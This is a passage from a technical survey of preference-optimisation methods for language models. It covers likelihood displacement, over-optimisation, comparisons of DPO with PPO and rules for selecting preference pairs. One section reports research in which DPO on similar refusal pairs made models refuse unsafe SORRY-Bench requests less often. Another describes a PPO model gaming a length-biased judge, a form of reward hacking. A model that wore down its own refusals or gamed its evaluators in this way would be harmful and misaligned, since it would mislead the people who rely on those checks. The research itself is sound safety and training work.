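Razin and colleagues studied a much simpler case, in which a model states in a single token whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

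| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |

The last row shows benign displacement, because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to words with a different or opposite meaning.

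Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many pairs or tokens, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token responses, and also appeared without SFT and with IPO. Squeezing alone cannot explain the first row either, because "No" was by far the most likely token and squeezing should have made it even more likely. The result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' explanation, which is based on the similarity of the two token vectors.

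### When safety training removes refusals

The same team then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. For every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses each from Gemma 2B-IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, and the team always labelled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

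DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the change.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". When Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the refusal rate still dropped. It also dropped with pairs of two non-refusals, which is less surprising because the chosen response complies with the request.

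The models had written both responses in every pair themselves, which should limit squeezing. Refusals still dropped, which shows that using a model's own responses does not protect it when the two responses are too similar.

### Which pairs cause displacement

Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO-Positive loss in 2024, suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a low edit distance, where few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues compared edit distance with their CHES score, which rises as the hidden states of the two responses become more similar. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by each measure, took 512 pairs from each of five points in each ranking, and trained a separate model on each subset.

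For every model tested, the CHES score correctly ranked the subsets by the change in the probability of chosen responses. That probability fell most in the subset with the highest scores and rose in the subset with the lowest. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden states alone predicted the change. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

Length may explain part of this success, because pairs with high scores often have a longer rejected response. Runs on 512 pairs also cannot show whether the ranking would hold in a mix of several hundred thousand, where all the other pairs also affect each response's probability. According to Razin and colleagues' theory, extra pairs can deepen the fall in probability, even when they concern different preferences.

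### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

In the opening example, the chosen response remains more probable than the rejected one while both probabilities fall, but in many real pairs it was never more probable. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Implicit reward accuracy only requires the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's to be higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

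They tested released models trained with DPO or RLHF and found accuracies below 60% on most common preference datasets. They also calculated the accuracy each model would have at the exact optimum of its training objective, using the votes of several raters to estimate the true win rates. These are the results on AlpacaFarm, with the ideal accuracy given as the median over a range of β.

| Model | Accuracy by total log-probability | Ideal | Accuracy by average per token | Ideal |
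|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Accuracies measured by total log-probability fall below 50% partly because chosen responses tend to be longer. The ideal values are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near certainty. But these two problems don't easily explain gaps this wide.

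Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data, three times each. When the validation loss reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap between responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

A short calculation explains why. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the log-ratio gap is at least c, which means that the pair's loss must satisfy

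$$\text{loss} \le \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta c}\right)$$

With β at 0.1, the loss must fall below 0.31 for a pair with c = 10 and below 0.007 for a pair with c = 50. Few pairs reach a loss below 0.007 before the model overfits, and a difference of 50 is not unusual for long responses.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model can rank two given texts wrongly and still write a better answer than either. The finding does show that preference training doesn't lead a model to assign every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected response it is paired with.

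### How quality falls with distance from the reference model

Over-optimisation occurs when the quantity being optimised keeps improving while the model's output gets worse. OpenAI had seen this with reward models, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

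For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With a weak constraint, most runs produced their best summaries within the first quarter of a single epoch and got worse from there. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the results well:

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the set-up, and the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The formula comes from earlier work on RLHF, and its fit here suggests that RLHF and DPO-style methods deteriorate in a similar way. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but not this formula in particular.

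For DPO and the hinge loss, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate, so these statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. Chen and colleagues similarly found that in a Pythia 2.8B run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but the win rate later fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on unseen pairs continued to improve. A developer who uses the loss to decide when to stop training may therefore stop too late.

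Over-optimisation depended on both the loss and the model size. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same setting, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed almost no over-optimisation. The 1B model began to deteriorate almost immediately. Larger models may therefore over-optimise less, but tests of three sizes from one family cannot establish what happens at hundreds of billions of parameters. The evidence that size reduces displacement is weaker. The 8B Llama model lost more of its refusals than the 2B Gemma model, though the two also differ in their earlier training.

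Researchers have since tried adjusting the KL penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. One such method, ε-DPO, reached a higher peak performance than DPO in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

### Whether displacement does harm

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some displacement is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If this works well, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio is approximately

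$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average has to fall whenever the policy changes. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, the average is −0.47 at the optimal policy, even though that policy raises the probability of the best response from 30% to 76%. The results of the summarisation runs are partly consistent with this argument, since win rates improved as the chosen responses became less likely, but declined once the fall passed a certain size.

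In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found the same hump in larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for up to one epoch with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. The best checkpoints had neither the highest probability for chosen responses nor the widest gap between chosen and rejected ones. Slightly lower probabilities for chosen responses were associated with more varied text and better scores, while higher ones were associated with better recall of facts on two question-answering benchmarks.

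They also found signs that the fall had gone too far. With DPO and IPO, the model's probability at first spread more evenly over its ten most likely next tokens, then concentrated again. This reversal often occurred around the time answer quality peaked. With the hinge loss, the ten most likely tokens together lost probability to less likely ones, which made the output more random. Monitoring these signs takes little compute, but the evidence for them is correlational, and a reward model's scores become less reliable as text becomes more unusual.

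Researchers disagree about whether displacement is harmful partly because they tested different tasks. Shi and colleagues mostly scored open-ended answers, where the probability lost by one good answer can easily go to another. In the refusal experiment, the alternative to a refusal was often a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues themselves think that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, given how well DPO works there. *AlphaPO* (2025) similarly argues that controlled displacement helps and excessive displacement harms, and it changes the shape of SimPO's reward to adjust the amount. The evidence supports this middle position for open-ended writing, but a fall in the chosen response's probability is more concerning for tasks with few acceptable answers.

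### Changing the data

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Most pairs with high scores contained two refusals or two non-refusals, so the filter favoured pairs with one of each. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the refusal rate instead of reducing it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, DPO again reduced the refusal rate.

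Discarding at least 85% of the data is reasonable when most pairs compare two refusals, but it could remove useful distinctions from a general dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against such filtering and proposes MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs and trains on pairs in order of difficulty. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them only to check small random changes to the model. A change counts as favourable if it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

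To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO started to lower their probability. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model with ordinary SFT before DPO, 65% after two epochs of DPO and 69% after four. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47%, 52% and 60%.

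### Protecting the chosen response in the loss

The most common remedy is to add an SFT term for the chosen response to the DPO loss, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Shi and colleagues tested four weights for the term on UltraFeedback. When the term barely changed the probability of chosen responses, it also had little effect on the quality of answers, and a higher probability was not always better. The term can therefore control displacement, but its usefulness depends on whether displacement was doing harm.

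DPO-Positive acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), it subtracts a penalty from the log-ratio gap:

$$h - \alpha \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Pal and colleagues used values of α from 5 to 500. In the opening example, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 4, so with α at 5 the penalty is 20 and the adjusted gap is 14 − 20 = −6. The loss is then 1.04 instead of 0.220, which is higher than at the start of training. Training can therefore no longer lower the loss by making both responses much less probable.

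Neither remedy controls which other responses gain or lose probability. MixDPO outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an added SFT term on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance between distributions. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, and uses an optimiser that avoids sharp regions of the loss.

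A training run can also damage a model without displacement. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 549 pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. The average log-probability of chosen tokens stayed within 0.08 of its reference value, while that of rejected tokens fell by about 14. The fall for rejected tokens therefore accounted for more than 96% of the growth in the implicit reward margin.

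Accuracy nevertheless fell by 30 percentage points on a task whose answer is one of five short labels. It fell by 3.5 points on writing tool calls and by 0.6 on extracting details from filings. Most of the pairs rewarded long analytical answers, which may be why the short labels suffered most, but Yuan did not test this explanation. The runs lasted 180 steps and changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, so the figures may not carry over to full training. Yuan also did no comparison run without the SFT term, so the term's effect on these declines is unknown.

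## Experiments that compare the objectives

A fair comparison of two objectives uses the same starting model, preference pairs and evaluation for both, and tunes both equally thoroughly. Early experiments often did not tune them equally. When researchers later did so, most of the reported differences between losses for preference pairs shrank or disappeared. The comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning is less settled, because PPO also uses a reward model and fresh samples, which DPO does not.

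### The original tests of DPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. The most controlled task was writing positive film reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave 150,000 preference pairs. The classifier's score was the true reward by definition, so the researchers didn't need a judge.

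Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO with four values of β between 0.05 and 5, and PPO with four targets for the KL divergence. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward (the classifier's scores) instead of a learned reward model's scores. PPO with the true reward directly optimises the quantity being compared, so its lower reward means that it stopped short of its own optimum. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard PPO is to run than of the merits of the objective.

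For summarisation, both methods started from the same fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model. GPT-4 compared their summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO was more stable. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 and a β of 0.5. They say they barely tuned β, so DPO may have had room to improve.

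The dialogue test used Anthropic's human-feedback data and Pythia 2.8B. DPO was the only computationally practical method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset. It did about as well as drawing 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The test provides little evidence about PPO, because the only PPO model was a public one, and none of the prompts or temperatures tried made it better than the base Pythia model.

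### PPO with better settings

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why PPO did badly in academic tests even though the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude relied on it. They found that much of the answer lay in how PPO was implemented. The table shows results for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's five programs passes the tests. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

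| Training | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% |

An advantage is an estimate of how much better a response did than expected, and normalising puts these estimates on a common scale within each batch. Iterative DPO trains on pairs that the model itself has generated. On the introductory problems, basic PPO scored 16 points lower than iterative DPO, and the tuned version scored 10 points higher. A researcher using the same model and problems could therefore have found either method better, depending on how PPO was tuned.

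PPO also did better than DPO in dialogue, where Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 queries, judging each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. It preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Human raters also preferred PPO, 45% to 29%, and a separate reward model scored it higher. Together, the three results make an advantage for PPO likely.

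The widest gap was on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset reduced it to zero. After one epoch, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. This fits the experiments on likelihood displacement, where lowering the probability of the chosen responses did the most damage when few answers were acceptable.

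Xu and colleagues did not tune the two methods equally, though. They made three improvements to PPO and selected its best checkpoint on validation data. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at 0.000001 and β at 0.1, and varied the batch size. Extra runs suggest that β was not the problem, because values from 0.05 to 0.2 barely changed DPO's results in dialogue or on APPS. They report no such check for the learning rate. DPO's score of zero shows that it can fail completely at ordinary settings, but it might have done better on these problems with other settings.

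### Comparing the effects of data and algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared DPO and PPO more broadly. They used both methods to train Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, on the same five datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each, but Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors to a public website, had only 20,465. The scores below are averages over six categories of ability, covering 11 benchmarks. Tulu 2 scored 56.8 before preference training.

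| Preference pairs | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic human feedback | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset where they compared the two, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of objective. Among the four datasets of equal size, switching from StackExchange to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 4.3 points. Across all 14 datasets they tried with DPO, scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, although those datasets also differed in size.

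UltraFeedback gives each response several separate quality scores and an overall score. Picking the chosen and rejected responses by the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, with the same prompts and the same pool of responses. The 0.7-point gain from this small change in labelling equals the average gain from using PPO instead of DPO.

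The gap between PPO and DPO also varied by ability. PPO did better on coding with all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average, but averaged 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its average advantage of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO was therefore not generally safer, but it may have limited the damage from pairs in which the preferred answer was toxic.

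Ivison and colleagues tuned DPO and PPO in pilot runs on two of the datasets, then kept the settings fixed. For DPO they tried β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and three learning rates, and settled on a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0000005. For PPO they tried four strengths of the KL penalty and several batch sizes. Their search was more even than that of Xu and colleagues, and it produced a much smaller gap between the two methods.

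PPO can also benefit from a larger reward model, which DPO does not use. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the score on UltraFeedback rose from 62.2 to 62.8. Nearly all the gain was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. They repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, where DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the large reward model 65.8. PPO needs much more computing time, however. On UltraFeedback it took three days on a pod of 256 TPUs, Google's AI chips, and its reward model took about ten hours more. DPO took nine hours on a pod no larger than that.

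### Judges that prefer long answers

Many of these comparisons use a language model as the judge, and the judge's instructions can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries more often than people did, so they wrote a second prompt that asked it to favour concise summaries without unimportant details. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat those PPO produced at a temperature of 0.

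| Model | GPT-4, simple instructions | GPT-4, asked for concision | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

GPT-4 ranked PPO slightly above DPO when given the simple instructions, but ranked DPO higher when the instructions also asked for concision. The human raters also preferred DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the concision instructions for their main summarisation results because the resulting win rates were closer to the human ones. That choice is reasonable, but it also favoured their own method, and readers could not tell which ranking to trust without the human ratings.

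On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. In the comparison between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Xu and colleagues measured about 60% agreement between GPT-4 and their raters. However, occasional disagreement matters less than a consistent preference for longer responses. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, while a length preference shifts it towards the method that produces longer responses. A larger sample does not correct that shift.

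AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark, uses a language model as judge. Such judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the benchmark has a length-controlled version that estimates what the win rate would be if the competing answers were equally long. A model can still learn other habits that raise its win rate with the judge.

Ivison and colleagues show how this can mislead a developer. They trained a PPO model for three epochs with a reward model based on GPT-4's preferences. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its accuracy in school mathematics peaked after one epoch and its ability to follow precise formatting instructions after half an epoch. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. The weakest setting produced the best AlpacaEval 2 score and a large drop in mathematics accuracy. They advise against relying only on benchmarks like AlpacaEval 2.

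Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, nevertheless argue that win rate is the right measure in principle. They require that an evaluation favour preferred responses and weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only a win rate, or a version that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails because it is measured on fixed pairs of responses that the model might never produce. However, the proof takes the preferences as given, so if the judge favours long answers, the win rate will reflect that.

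### Direct losses with equal tuning

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO consistently outperformed existing methods, including DPO, without exploiting the judges' preference for longer responses. Many other papers on new losses have made similar claims. However, Ivison and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in 2024, cite two comparisons across methods that found the variants performed largely the same.

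Tuning is a likely reason for the conflict, because the best settings vary widely between models and losses. SimPO's best β was 2 for one Mistral model, but Meng and colleagues note that 10 can work better for the instruction-tuned Llama 3. Tang and colleagues had found that the best β for summarisation differed about tenfold between losses. An author who tunes a new method carefully but runs the older ones at default values can therefore find an improvement that does not come from the loss.

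Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, set out to remove this problem. They compared eight losses, each starting from the same SFT model and using the same pairs. For every loss they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates between 0.0000003 and 0.000001, and compared the best results. They repeated the search for three set-ups:

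- Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o judging 500 examples
- Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback
- Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback

The experiments used length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard for UltraFeedback, both of which use a model as judge. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics.

After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared. It made little difference whether a loss scored responses by their log-ratio to a reference model, as DPO does, or by their odds, as ORPO does.

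The remaining difference was that pairwise losses produced better models than pointwise ones, and this distinction mattered more than any other feature of the loss. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise losses, which raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's independently of each other.

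Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the effect to prompt-specific biases in the data. For example, suppose the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected one −1. A pairwise logistic loss is then 0.13, and a pointwise one, which adds −log σ(1) for each response, is 0.63. If something about the prompt raises both scores by 3, the pairwise loss stays at 0.13 because the difference between the scores is unchanged. The pointwise loss rises to 2.1, and nearly all of its gradient goes towards lowering the rejected response's score, although the model ranks the pair as well as before.

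The gap appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty and mostly disappeared elsewhere, so a comparison on a single easy or very hard task can miss it. KTO was not among the eight losses tested, and it differs from the four pointwise losses because its reference point moves, so this result does not establish how KTO would rank.

ORPO needed the most changes to compete on equal terms. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved its fine-tuning term into a separate stage and added a β that scales the log-odds, and both changes improved its results. The modified version holds up well against DPO and still needs no reference model, but it loses ORPO's main convenience, which was training in a single stage.

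The separate fine-tuning stage can be small. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of 207,865 conversations, before applying each loss. With 5% to 10% of the conversations, most methods reached at least 95% of their score with the full set.

When the objectives are tuned equally, SimPO may have no general advantage over DPO, although Raheja and Pochhi still ask in a January 2026 survey why SimPO outperforms DPO despite being simpler. However, the equally tuned results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly from one preference dataset.

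### Offline and on-policy pairs

Iterative DPO helps separate the effect of PPO's algorithm from the effect of its fresh samples. Xu and colleagues used a version for dialogue and safety in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B, with starting models matched for each task as closely as the available results allow. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a published model, and all scores come from evaluation models that were not used in training.

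| Method | Dialogue score | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 0.611 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.6% | +4.47 |

In dialogue, iterative DPO closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. On the safety data, it closed the whole gap by the second of its four rounds, but the model became less helpful, while PPO made it both safe and helpful. The improvement cannot be attributed to on-policy data alone, because people labelled the dataset's pairs but a reward model labelled the new ones, and the repeated rounds involved more training.

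For code, Xu and colleagues drew five programs per APPS problem from the starting model and labelled them with the automatic tests, which make almost no errors. Even with these fresh samples, iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at all three sizes, from 7 to 34 billion parameters. On CodeContests, it solved 3.2% of the problems, compared with 0% for offline DPO and 15.2% for the SFT model. The APPS pairs were only partly on-policy, because the model often failed to write any correct program and Xu and colleagues then used the dataset's solution as the chosen response.

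DPO's results also depend more than PPO's on how close the starting model is to the data. With a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama as the reference model, DPO solved an average of 0.24% of APPS problems without prior fine-tuning and 12.8% with it. PPO solved 13.8% without fine-tuning and 15.1% with it. This supports the common practice of fine-tuning before DPO, and means that a comparison that skips this step puts DPO at a severe disadvantage.

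A change that Ivison and colleagues made to speed up PPO also provides a cleaner test of how much fresh data matters. Their program originally generated 64 responses and updated the model once before generating more. They changed it to generate 512 responses at a time and make eight updates, so the later updates used responses from a slightly outdated policy. They kept the reward model, prompts and number of updates the same. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

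That drop is about as large as PPO's average lead over DPO, but both are close to the variation between runs. Ivison and colleagues report 61.7 for the standard set-up in this experiment and 62.2 for the same set-up in their main comparison, so a half-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence. Their overall result for PPO is more secure because PPO beat DPO on five datasets.

A 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues, as described by Ivison and colleagues, found that sampling new responses from the model during training and explicitly lowering the probability of bad responses mattered most when the best responses were very different from what the base model usually writes and the preference data were skewed. Generating new responses adds less if the dataset already contains good answers that resemble the model's own.

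Recent practice is mixed on how much on-policy data matters. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF with examples up to 2026, Lambert reports that including some responses from the model being trained helps DPO, because the loss then acts on text the model is likely to write. But he also cites a later argument by Geng and colleagues that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them, an approach Olmo 3 followed. The two claims are compatible if a large, consistent gap can compensate for text the model is unlikely to write.

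### Which differences survive

The evidence no longer supports a general ranking of pairwise losses for fixed datasets. A developer can choose between DPO, IPO, SimPO and a two-stage ORPO based on memory use or ease of tuning. The four pointwise losses still performed worse than the pairwise losses when all were tuned equally, at least on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

PPO outperforms offline DPO in the published comparisons, but the margin varies greatly. It averaged less than one point across general benchmarks and was large on competitive programming, where automatic tests can score newly generated solutions. Gorbatovski and colleagues retuned the direct losses on every dataset, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues did so for both PPO and DPO. The smaller estimate is the safer guide to ordinary instruction-following because that comparison used matched data and a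 reasonable search for settings for both methods.

Zhang and Ranganath offer an explanation for the inconsistent results of reinforcement learning. They separate methods that directly optimise some form of win rate, including RLHF, from those that do not, including DPO. In theory, the first group has an advantage because any improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. In their experiments, however, these methods did worse than the theory suggests because they were hard to optimise. How well a run optimised its objective predicted its final win rate better than the choice of objective did. They recommend running reinforcement learning with several random seeds, and choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

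Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3 and co-wrote the study by Ivison and colleagues, reaches a similar judgement from practice. He considers the choice among direct losses far less important than the base model and the data, and says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Laboratories with enough engineers can get higher peak performance from other methods. For everyone else, the measurements of Ivison and colleagues suggest that better pairs are the easier way to improve a model. Switching DPO's training data from StackExchange to UltraFeedback raised scores by several times as many points as replacing DPO with PPO did on either dataset.

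## Experiments that change which pairs are used

Better pairs tend to improve a model more than a better objective does, so researchers have looked for ways to identify good pairs. They keep the loss fixed, usually DPO, and either train on a subset of a dataset or replace the responses in its pairs. Several teams report that a well-chosen subset works better than the whole dataset, but some of their selection rules contradict each other.

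### What the selection rules compute

Most rules for selecting pairs rank them by a gap between the two responses. The gap can be the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives them, or the implicit reward margin, which requires both a model that has already had some DPO training and that model's reference model.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favour large gaps. They treat labelling errors as random noise added to the true difference in reward, and show that this noise shrinks the learned reward towards zero. Noise is less likely to reverse a large gap. Their method, BeeS, converts the reward model's gap and the implicit margin into two rough probabilities that the label is right, p₁ and p₂, and combines them:

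$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly. The implicit margins come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which they regard as the most difficult, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model has not yet separated. Their argument covers only margins of zero or more, but their rule ranks margins by signed value, so it selects the most negative ones first. They compute the margins with a public Llama 3 model already trained with several rounds of DPO, then train a different model on the selected pairs.

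Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also look for difficult pairs, but discard them. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half, trains a model on each half, and measures each pair's DPO loss under the model that was not trained on it. They repeat this three times, average the losses and keep the pairs with the lowest average loss. Since a pair's loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), this in effect keeps pairs with large implicit margins.

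The following invented example applies two of these rules to five pairs, with room for two in the subset.

| Pair | Reward model's gap | Implicit reward margin | DPO loss | Largest reward gap | Smallest implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | Keep | Drop |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Keep | Drop |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.34 | Drop | Drop |
| D | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.85 | Drop | Keep |
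| E | −1.0 | −1.2 | 1.46 | Drop | Keep |

The two subsets have no pair in common. E appears to be mislabelled on both measures, yet the smallest-margin rule selects it first. Keeping the two pairs with the lowest losses would give a third subset, A and C.

### Rules based on gradients

A more direct approach is to estimate what training on a pair would do to the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the influence function, which in its simplified form is an inner product of two gradients:

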